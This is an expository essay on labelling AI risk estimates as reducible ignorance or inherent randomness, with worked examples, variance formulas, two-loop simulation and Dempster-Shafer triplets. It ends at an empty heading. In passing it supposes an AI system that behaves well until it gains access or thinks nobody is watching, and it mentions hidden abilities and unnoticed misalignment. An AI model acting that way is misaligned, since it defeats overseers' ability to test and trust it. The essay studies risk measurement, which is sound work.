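# Labeling AI risk estimates as open questions or inherent randomness

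## The two kinds of uncertainty and the AI estimates they apply to

An estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence can be uncertain for two reasons. There may be facts that nobody has yet found out, and there may be chance in the outcome itself, which no study would take away. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference with a die. (Andrew Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University; "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

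A player is about to roll a six-sided die but has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. She could reasonably put the probability of a star at 1/3, since one of the three faces she has seen has a star. The evidence allows her only 1/6 confidence that a star will come up, because she knows of only one star among the six faces. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might also have stars. These values differ because she doesn't know what is on the unseen faces. Lohn builds a method on the last two, calling them Belief and Plausibility.

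The hidden faces have between zero and three stars, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. Suppose she turns the die over and finds one more star. Two of the six faces have stars, so the chance is 1/3, the same as her original estimate. But more looking can't change this estimate, whereas seeing the hidden faces could have changed the original one a lot.

Reducible uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so research could shrink it. Its technical name is epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge. Inherent randomness is the uncertainty that remains however much one learns within a given model of the problem. Specialists call it aleatory or aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice.

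Outside games, the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. An appendix to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Engineers may not know the false alarm rate, but they can test the detector to estimate it. Even with a good estimate, whether a false alarm will occur on a particular day is a matter of chance. The appendix also warns about the word "reducible", because research can increase uncertainty by uncovering sources of it that nobody had recognized, and a better decision may depend on finding them.

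All of this assumes that the die has six faces and that the roll is fair, but somebody may have loaded the die or may swap it for another before the throw. Structural uncertainty is this kind of doubt about whether a model has the right parts and connections, as distinct from doubt about its numbers. It also comes from missing knowledge, but measuring the numbers more carefully does not reduce it, and a player who has never thought of loaded dice will not think to check for them. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI, argues that AI involves an extreme form of structural uncertainty, in which people cannot even conceive of all the events that matter.

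### Three kinds of AI estimate

An uncertainty label on an estimate separates the uncertainty that research could reduce from the uncertainty that it could not. Three kinds of estimate about AI might have one: the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, the outputs of quantitative risk models, and expert forecasts.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent example. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, got access to OpenAI's new flagship model on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its release, and tested its biological abilities and its safeguards. The model was highly capable, but not distinctly more so than earlier ones. More worryingly, an early variant with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests on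 a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Developers use results like these to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released with the model, groups many of its tests by the capability threshold they help to assess, meaning the level of ability that triggers safeguards.

Evaluations are often inconclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written for governments, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It was defensible to add safeguards without knowing whether the models posed this risk, but readers can't tell from "could not rule out" whether a better test was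 available or what it would have cost.

A quantitative risk model goes on from what an AI can do to how much harm might follow. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, put the relation plainly: capability scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output. Their colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, have built such models for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, took nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and for each one multiplied four quantities:

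expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues estimated each quantity first for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers with AI of a given skill, measured by its scores on two public tests of hacking ability. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the AI figures for one scenario, with a range around each figure. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers had a language model play the experts. They then used a computer to draw values from the ranges many times and multiply them, which gave a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single sum. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. The researchers want developers to use such figures to decide what to release, and regulators to use them to set risk thresholds, the levels of estimated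 harm above which an activity must stop or change, but they advise against relying on their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Expert forecasts are the most direct of the three. They usually come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgments from experts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that would kill more than 100,000 people. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, the median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also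 guarded their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These figures are directly relevant to whether a legislature should pass a screening law. Bengio and colleagues also drew on the institute's research to give policymakers more specific forecasts.

Most of the forecasters thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. So a good part of the experts' uncertainty was about a present fact that one test could establish, which a reader could not have learned from the 0.3% figure.

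### Two models with the same 5% risk

Suppose a company must decide whether to release two AI models, and its analysts estimate that each has a 5% chance of contributing to a major attack in the following year.

The analysts' only uncertainty about Model A is whether it can talk a novice through a laboratory step that has always stopped novices. They think there is a 5% chance that it can, and they expect an attack if it can and none if it can't. A six-month trial would settle the question. There is a 95% chance that the trial would only delay the release of a harmless model by six months, and a 5% chance that it would let the company avoid a disaster.

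With Model B, the analysts already know what the model can do. Their 5% is the chance that an attacker, an opportunity and a run of luck coincide in a given year. Six months of study would leave it at 5%, so waiting would have the same drawbacks as for Model A but no benefit. The company can accept the risk, refuse it, or change the model and its safeguards to reduce the chance. The National Academies draw the same contrast for nuclear decisions. More research before deciding may be worth it when the obstacle is ignorance, if there is time and the cost is bearable, but when the obstacle is chance, the main remedy is a more reliable detector.

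The two estimates also imply different risks over time. If Model B stays in use for ten years, with an independent 5% chance of an attack each year, the probability of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For Model A, the probability is still 5% after ten years, because the uncertain fact is either true or false from the start and does not change from year to year. A government that sees only "5% a year" for both models cannot tell these cases apart.

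Real estimates mix the two kinds of uncertainty more than these examples do, and real studies resolve less of it. The closest study so far to Model A's trial is one that Active Site, a nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with the internet alone and some with language models as well. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models did help somewhat with one task, growing human cells, according to the trial's write-up, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance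 in Biology* (2026).

Sixty-five of the forecasters then reconsidered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered them, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts became much closer together. Some of this convergence may be due to conversation rather than the trial, since the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. Still, a two-month experiment changed the estimate, so some of the uncertainty in it was reducible. It is unclear how much of the remaining 0.2% is due to chance, because that depends on things the trial did not measure, such as whether anyone with the skill will want to cause an outbreak, and people are ignorant about those as well.

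### Whether to say which is which

Developers sometimes express their risk estimates in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice (a misaligned model is, roughly, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend). The report also lists limitations, for instance that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. An outsider cannot tell from the words "very unlikely" alone whether another six months of testing would be likely to change the verdict.

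Should dangerous-capability evaluations and AI risk forecasts carry a label that does tell them? People who work on risk give three different answers.

Some favor labeling the two kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies hold that analysts must address and communicate both, because the distinction matters for decisions and is "not just philosophical". *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests a modest version for AI, in which an evaluator unsure of her figure could report a chance of between 25% and 50% that a model will give inaccurate information, instead of 40%. The range, together with a statement of how strong the underlying knowledge is, would help whoever receives the result decide whether to gather more data or change the plan.

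Others think that nearly all AI risk estimates belong in the same category. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates because AI catastrophes, unlike ordinary computer break-ins, have no history of repeated events from which to calculate a rate. He would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Touzet and colleagues also find the uncertainty largely epistemic, and expect it to stay that way as long as developers train models on data instead of designing them part by part. If "mostly reducible" fits nearly every estimate, readers learn little from the label unless they are also told which fact is missing and which study could supply it. "Reducible" may also be too optimistic where nobody yet knows how to do the study. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points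 out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control.

The remaining group doubts that the two kinds can be separated except by convention. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Most people treat the result as pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance, so what looked like randomness would be missing knowledge. On this view, the distinction is clear only within a particular model of the problem, which is why the definition of inherent randomness has to mention a model. Two careful analysts with different models could therefore both estimate a risk at 5% but disagree about whether to label it an open question or inherent randomness.

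## How an estimate is split into the two parts

Analysts usually separate the two kinds of uncertainty by using probability twice. Let p be the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe in a given month. Analysts rarely know p, so they assign probabilities to its possible values, with more credible values getting more. The outcome, Y, is then 1 (a catastrophe) with chance p and 0 otherwise. The process is like drawing a die from a bag of differently marked dice and rolling it. Not knowing which die was drawn is missing knowledge, and the roll is chance. The single figure that analysts publish, such as 5%, is the average of the possible values of p, weighted by their probabilities.

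### The variance formula

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. A standard result, the law of total variance, divides the variance of the outcome into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|p)] + Var(E[Y|p])

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the spread that would remain in the outcome if the analyst knew p, averaged over the possible values of p. This is the inherent randomness. The second term is the spread in the analyst's expectation as p varies, and this is the reducible uncertainty. When the outcome is yes or no, its average given p is just p and its variance given p is p(1 − p), so the formula becomes:

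Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the terms as forecasting errors. A forecaster who must give a number for Y is penalized by the square of her error. Her best forecast is the average of p, which gives an expected penalty of Var(Y). If she knew the true p, her expected penalty would fall to the first term. The second term is the expected reduction from learning p. That part of the uncertainty would go away if she learned p, but there may be no known way to find it. Machine-learning researchers still use this split for systems that sort things into categories, for instance in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026).

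The two models from the previous section each have an estimated risk of 5%. For Model B, the analysts know that p is 0.05, so the first term is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the second is zero. For Model A, they think there is a 5% probability that p is 1 and a 95% probability that it is 0. The first term is zero, because p(1 − p) is zero at both values, and the second is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The total is the same for both models, but it comes entirely from the first term for Model B and entirely from the second for Model A. Sale and colleagues require any sensible measure of inherent randomness to be zero, as it is for Model A, when the only possibilities are "certain to happen" and "certain not to".

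For a single yes-or-no event, the sum of the two terms depends only on the headline number m, which is the average of p. The first term is m − E[p²] and the second is E[p²] − m², so they add up to m(1 − m). Nobody can work out the label from m alone, so the analyst also has to publish something about the distribution of p.

### Five percent a month

The two models give different probabilities of failure over several months. Suppose the estimate is a 5% chance of failure in one month, and the operator wants to run the system for five years. If the chance is independent each month, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the system either fails in the first month or never does, the probability over five years is still 5%, and it drops to zero after one safe month.

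Many real cases are in between, because the analyst thinks there is a steady monthly chance but does not know what it is. Statisticians often describe an unknown chance with a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers. Beta(0.5, 9.5) has an average of 0.5/(0.5 + 9.5), or 5%. It puts half the probability on monthly chances below 2.4%, but 5% on chances above 19%.

The probability of getting through 60 months safely is the average of (1 − p)⁶⁰ over this distribution, which is about 37%, so the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. This is lower than 95% because each safe month is evidence that p is low. Each safe month adds 1 to the distribution's second number, so the estimate for the next month is 0.5/11, or 4.5%, after one safe month and 0.5/70, or about 0.7%, after 60.

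| What the analyst knows | Inherent randomness, one month | Reducible uncertainty, one month | Chance of a failure within 60 months | Monthly estimate after 60 safe months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly chance is 5% | 0.0475 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| The monthly chance is unknown but averages 5% | 0.0432 | 0.0043 | 63% | 0.7% |
| There is a 5% probability that the system is certain to fail | 0 | 0.0475 | 5% | 0% |

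In the middle row, the reducible part is only 9% of the variance for a single month. For the five-year question, the relevant unknown is the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰, and the same formula makes the reducible part 58% of the total. The analyst knows the same amount in both cases, but the luck of particular months tends to even out over a long run, whereas a mistake about p affects every month. An uncertainty label therefore needs to give the period it covers, since the one-month figure alone suggests that research into p would hardly be worthwhile.

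The percentage also depends on how one measures uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers more often use entropy, a measure from information theory, which puts the reducible part of the one-month case at 18% instead of 9%. Sale and colleagues prefer variance, partly because the entropy measure of reducible uncertainty can change when the analyst's distribution moves up or down without getting any wider. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out an oddity in variance too. The variance of p is three times as large for an analyst split evenly between "certain to fail" and "certain to be safe" as for one who considers every value of p equally credible, even though the second analyst might seem to know less. Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) that two categories are too few for all the quantities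 that researchers have in mind. Because the inputs for AI risk are rough, a label such as "mostly reducible over five years" is probably as precise as the method can support.

### When risks add up

Whether uncertainty accumulates over time in the table depends on whether failures in different months are independent, meaning that a failure in one month makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. It does not depend on whether the uncertainty comes from randomness or ignorance.

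A random event may happen only once. Suppose luck in training decides whether an AI system ends up with dangerous goals, with a 5% chance that it does. That event is over before anyone switches the system on, so running it for longer, or running more copies of it, does not repeat the random draw.

Risk that comes from ignorance can also accumulate the way risk from chance does. Suppose a system has no randomness but has fixed flaws that make it fail on 1% of all possible questions, and nobody knows which ones. Each new question carries a roughly independent 1% risk, so the probability of at least one failure in 200 different questions is about 87%. Asking the same question 200 times leaves the risk at 1%, because the system gives the same answer each time.

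New software and hardware often fail soon after launch and are fairly reliable from then on, so a steady monthly rate would understate the early risk and overstate the later risk. Estimating the chance that a system ever becomes dangerous during its planned use would avoid this problem. A rate is still useful to an operator who intends to run a system only briefly or expects better safeguards later.

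The fall from 5% to 0.7% depends on another assumption, that a dangerous system would be equally likely to fail in every month. An AI system might instead behave well until it has more access or believes that nobody is watching. Suppose the analyst starts with a 5% credence that a system is dangerous, and let s be the probability that a dangerous system would get through 60 months without an incident. After 60 safe months, her credence should be:

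0.05s / (0.05s + 0.95)

If a dangerous system would certainly have shown signs of danger by now, s is 0 and the credence falls to 0. If s is 0.5, the credence falls to 2.6%. If a dangerous system would certainly have shown no signs, s is 1 and the credence stays at 5%, however long the safe record is. The uncertainty is still reducible in principle, since the system either is dangerous or is not, but reducing it would take some other study than watching the system run.

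### Two-loop simulation

A risk model may have dozens of uncertain inputs, too many for formulas like these. Analysts then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for the inputs, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Done in the simplest way, this produces a single spread of results that mixes missing knowledge with chance. Two-loop simulation keeps them apart. Pouillot, Delignette-Muller and colleagues, in *The mc2d package*, a manual for software that does this, describe a procedure along these lines:

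1. Sort the inputs into those that are unknown and those that vary by chance. If an input varies by chance in a way that is itself unknown, treat the numbers that describe the variation as unknown inputs.
2. In the outer loop, draw one value for each unknown input and hold these values fixed.
3. In the inner loop, draw the chance inputs many times with the unknown inputs still fixed, and record a summary of the results, such as the average risk.
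4. Go back to step 2, draw new values for the unknown inputs and run the inner loop again. Repeat this many times.
5. Compare the summaries. They differ because of what the analyst does not know, while the spread inside each inner run comes from chance.

Their example uses invented data on children under three who eat ground beef from a batch contaminated with *E. coli*. Some children eat more than others, and some families cook the meat less thoroughly. The first simulation includes only this variation. It assumes that the number of bacteria per gram and the chance that each one causes illness are known. The average risk is about 5%, and 2.5% of the children face a risk above 20%. The second simulation treats those two quantities as unknown and draws them 101 times in an outer loop, with 1,001 inner draws for each. Its best estimate of the average risk is 4.6%, with a 95% interval from 2.4%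 to 7.9%. Laboratory tests on the batch could narrow that interval, but they would not change how much children eat.

When the same procedure is applied to the middle case in the table, the outer loop draws a monthly chance from Beta(0.5, 9.5), and the inner loop runs 60 months many times with that chance and records how often a failure occurs. The average over all the outer draws is the 63% from before, but the middle 90% of the recorded values run from about 1% to almost 100%, and half of them are above 77%. The analyst has found that the risk could be almost anything and that it would be very useful to learn its actual value. A government that saw only "63% over five years" might instead picture a risk slightly worse than a coin toss.

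After such a simulation, an analyst can check which unknown inputs change the result most. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) recommends considering more research on an input that matters a great deal. The main practical advantage over a single loop is that the analyst can see which study is worth doing.

The outer loop is the weak point because the analyst has to decide what to assume about how likely each value of an unknown input is. Dakota's *Advanced Model Recursions*, part of the manual for a simulation toolkit from Sandia National Laboratories, describes three options. The strongest assumption is a full probability distribution for each unknown input, which allows the analyst to report averages and percentiles. The weakest is a range with no assumption about which values in it are more likely, which allows the analyst to report only the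 lowest and highest results. A third method, which uses Belief and Plausibility, falls between these. The manual warns that statistics from the outer loop are only as meaningful as the distributions that went into it. If an analyst chooses a flat distribution for lack of a better idea, the resulting 95% interval is no more reliable than that choice.

Nuclear engineers and food-safety analysts have used two loops for years, but the practice is far from universal. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) find in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that engineers still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty in their calculations, even though the theory is well understood. Several published models of AI risk also use simulation, and in *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates favors reporting the whole spread of results because "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by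 several orders of magnitude. With two loops, the analyst still has to decide which inputs belong in each loop before running the simulation.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Lohn's alternative doesn't use a distribution over p. It comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, in which evidence can count for an outcome, against it, or neither. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses a man of murder. Her testimony justifies 80% Belief in his guilt. The remaining 20% is ignorance rather than Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her testimony isn't evidence either way.

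For AI risk, an expert would give three numbers that add up to one: how certain she is of a catastrophe (C), how certain she is that there will be none (N), and how much she does not know (I). Lohn writes them as a triplet, [C, N, I]. The other quantities follow from it:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The die with three hidden faces is represented as [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], from which we can recover the Belief of 1/6, the Plausibility of 4/6 and the probability of 1/3.

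Suppose two experts each put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.25. The first has studied the question and reached a view. Her triplet is [0.25, 0.75, 0], which gives a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. She has no ignorance, so her Belief and Plausibility are also 0.25. The second expert has almost no evidence for or against a catastrophe. His triplet is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which gives the same probability, since 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25, but his Belief is 0.001 and his Plausibility is 0.997. Policymakers who ask the experts only for a probability won't learn about this difference.

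Experts can also disagree less than their probabilities suggest. Lohn considers two groups of forecasters whose estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of 250. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005 if the skeptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for extinction and disagree about the evidence against it. This is only a possibility because nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, but two more questions would have shown whether it was true.

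Both triplets give a probability of 0.25 because Lohn's formula uses only the ratio of C to N and leaves out I. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would keep the first expert's probability at 0.25 but raise the second's to 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.5. Lohn's formula gives no probability for an expert who knows nothing, with the triplet [0, 0, 1], because it would require dividing zero by zero.

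Ignorance in a triplet also differs from reducible uncertainty. Suppose a factory has put a faulty part in exactly 5% of the devices it makes, and a customer owns one of the devices. Her evidence for the 5% figure is excellent, so her triplet is arguably [0.05, 0.95, 0], with no ignorance. But she could open the device and find out whether it has the faulty part, so under the variance formula all of her uncertainty is reducible. A label needs to show whether more research would change an estimate, and a triplet is better at showing how much evidence supports it.

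### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, would say that a distribution over p already contains what the triplet adds. The expert who has studied the question might have the distribution Beta(250, 750), and the one with little to go on might have Beta(0.25, 0.75). Both average 0.25, but the first has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point and the second of about 31, which shows the difference in evidence. An analyst can also use a distribution to calculate the risk over 60 months or to update after a safe year, and can't do either with a triplet alone. The two approaches are close enough that *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a paper on prediction in Earth science, derives both a variance split and a Dempster-Shafer measure of ignorance from the same model, though it notes that they have different forms.

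Lohn answers that a distribution forces the analyst to assume a shape that the evidence rarely justifies. Kutej and Rass (2026) agree in their review of the field, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, that precise distributions can seem misleadingly objective when knowledge is thin. Kerkvliet and Meester (2015), in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, illustrate the problem with a crime on an island. The police are certain that one of the inhabitants did it but have no evidence about any particular person. If there are 1,000 inhabitants, the usual Bayesian starting point is a probability of 0.001 for each. Kerkvliet and Meester would rather assign a Belief of 1 to the whole population and 0 to each individual, which ordinary probability does not allow. They show that the two starting points lead to different conclusions, so spreading probability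 evenly is not a neutral way to express ignorance.

This is a fair objection to any single distribution. An analyst can address much of it by trying several distributions and reporting how much the answer changes, or by using bare ranges in the outer loop. Belief and Plausibility have the same underlying difficulty, because somebody still has to choose the numbers. Kutej and Rass find that methods of this family depend heavily on subjective choices, lack common standards for calibration and can be hard to validate. Lohn also accepts that experts may be less accurate with triplets than with probabilities, which they have more practice estimating.

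### Combining several experts

The most serious objections concern how an analyst merges the views of several experts. The traditional method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the experts' numbers together, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest until they add up to one.

Lohn applies it to two experts who assign 15% and 20% to a catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. They agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Discarding it gives a 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, chance of catastrophe, far below either expert's estimate. This has some logic if the experts have separate evidence, because two independent reasons to expect no catastrophe are stronger than one. But AI experts have mostly read the same papers. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling,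 which would give about 17% here.

Another option, Yager's rule, counts the conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. This gives the same two experts a combined Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the analyst had instead read their remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, both rules would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. Estimates of 15% and 20% can therefore lead to combined values from 3% to 100%, depending on the analyst's later choices.

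The best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a brain tumor and gives meningitis 1%. Another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion and also gives meningitis 1%. Meningitis is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule assigns it 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given meningitis 10%. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) especially criticizes the fact that the output can stop depending on the experts' numbers. Defenders of the rule reply that analysts should check for conflict first, or give less weight to unreliable sources. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* responds that no theory establishes in advance when to trust the result, and that the two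 doctors may be equally reliable.

Kerkvliet and Meester also reject the rule, because they think it confuses independent evidence with independent events, but they keep Belief and rebuild its mathematics without the rule. Lohn concedes that the rules can produce paradoxes, and he doesn't recommend any one of them for every case. Policymakers can ask the extra questions he proposes without using any rule, as long as they keep the experts' answers separate.

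## Who decides what counts as reducible

Before running a two-loop simulation, an analyst has to sort the inputs into unknown ones and random ones. The best-known advice on this comes from structural engineering. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, propose calling an uncertainty epistemic if the analyst sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining her model, and aleatory if she doesn't. The label then depends on her model and purpose as well as on what she is studying. Two engineers could sort the same input differently and both be right, because one of them has a better instrument or more time.

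### The same building before and after construction

Li and colleagues give the example of a structure that fails if the load on it exceeds its strength. The strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a bell curve, the probability of failure is about 0.27%. So far, all of the uncertainty is inherent randomness. In practice, engineers estimate the averages from limited data, which adds reducible uncertainty. The probability of failure is 1% if the true average strength is 45 and 0.06% if it is 55.

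Li and colleagues treat randomness as a property of the structure and ignorance as a property of the person analyzing it. But a quantity like strength can move from one category to the other. Suppose the strength of concrete varies from batch to batch. An engineer designing a building can't test a batch that doesn't exist yet, so she treats its strength as random. Once the building is up, the strength is fixed, and she can drill out samples and measure it. If the strength is 50, the probability of failure is practically zero, but if it is 25, the probability is about 11%. Until she tests the concrete, her estimate is still 0.27%. The label has changed from randomness to ignorance only because she can now run the test.

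Misclassifying inputs can also produce wrong estimates because, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn, missing knowledge can make random events depend on one another. If ten buildings use concrete from the same batch, they are probably all weak or all strong. An engineer who treats each building's strength as independent will underestimate the probability that several fail together. Similarly, if a thousand copies of an AI model share an unknown flaw, treating their failures as independent will underestimate the probability that many fail together.

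The choice of model matters even when nobody can run a new test. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter by a panel that reviewed methods for estimating earthquake hazard, considers a site in the eastern United States. One analyst might assume that earthquakes occur at random across the region. Another might model individual faults, without knowing how many there are, where they are or how much stress they are under. Since geologists know little about these faults, the two analysts would get about the same average hazard, but the second would classify much more of the uncertainty as missing knowledge. A decision based on the average would be the same under both models, but one based on the median or any other percentile of the analyst's range would depend on what the panel calls an "essentially arbitrary" choice. A company that had to keep the 95th percentile of its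 risk estimate below a limit might meet that limit by switching to a cruder model.

Calling the label itself "arbitrary" may be too strong. Liou and Abrahamson (2023), in *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, agree that simpler models contain more randomness, but argue that the labels are unambiguous once an analyst has chosen a model. If she publishes the model, others can check her labels. There may also be randomness that no model could remove. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the idea that randomness depends on the model has clear limits in fundamental physics, where chance is part of the theory. The main uncertainties about AI risk are far from those limits.

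### The dispute in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the same two terms but disagree about what they mean. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists nine schools of thought, some of which contradict each other. In its main example, a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Researchers who measure missing knowledge by how much the remaining possibilities' predictions differ would say that it is at its maximum. Those who count the remaining possibilities would say that almost no knowledge is missing, because only two are left. A third group would need to know how much similar data the learner has seen, because that is what they measure. All three would agree that one flip would show which coin it is, which is what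 someone deciding whether to flip it needs to know.

Researchers also disagree about structural uncertainty. If a researcher fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data she collects. Some call this error random because more data can't remove it, while others call it missing knowledge because a better model could. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show how easily randomness and missing knowledge can be confused. They trained neural networks on an artificial problem where they knew the true probabilities. With 20,000 examples, the smallest networks were still more uncertain than they should have been. An analyst might mistake this excess uncertainty for noise, since more data would not have reduced it, but it disappeared in larger networks. The researchers conclude that uncertainty is reducible only with respect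 to a stated resource, such as data, computation or model size.

Bickford-Smith and colleagues would replace the two categories. They argue that researchers have used the terms to mean at least four things: how uncertain a prediction is, how much more data would help, how accurate the predictions are, and how widely the data vary. They would start from a decision and the loss each possible outcome would bring. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects even if she takes the action she believes is best. The reducible part is how much she expects that loss to fall if she first collects some specified data. On this definition, ignorance about an AI model's skill at chemistry could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to let the model answer chemistry questions, and not at all to one that has already decided to block them. The method relies on the person's own beliefs,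 so it can't show whether those beliefs are right.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), who also wrote the blog post, think in *Position* that the categories "reducible" and "irreducible" work especially badly for chatbots. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter movie came out, the answer depends on the country. A chatbot that has to answer immediately can't reduce this uncertainty, but one that can ask a question can. When it stops asking, the uncertainty becomes irreducible again, at least until it has another question to ask. Kirchhof and colleagues would instead study what the user has left out, which questions the chatbot should ask, and how it can explain any remaining doubt in words. They accept that the old terms can still convey roughly what a researcher means, but want anyone who uses them to define them.

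Even researchers who agree on the definitions may not be able to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an experiment in which estimates of the two ranked cases in almost the same order, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Researchers can also contradict themselves when they use the terms. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* describes a group that classified the ambiguity of a question as inherent randomness and then proposed to remove it by asking the user what she meant. The paper defines uncertainty as epistemic if an experiment can reduce it, so the label depends on which experiments are available.

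The two categories still have defenders. In a 2026 paper summarized by Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues argue that the critics have found faults in particular formulas but not in the distinction itself, which always depends on a stated setup. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both accept that calling uncertainty "reducible" means little until someone specifies what would reduce it.

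Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small mathematical example to prove that uncertainty can come entirely from missing knowledge and still not shrink with more of the usual data. The example can be pictured as a hidden switch, either on or off, and two rooms with lights. In the first room, the light flashes at random whatever the position of the switch. In the second, the light is on exactly when the switch is. Someone who collects data only in the first room will never learn anything about the switch, however much they collect, but a single look into the second room would show its position. Young therefore divides missing knowledge into the part that more of the same data would remove and the part that requires data from somewhere else.

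### Four uncertainties about AI

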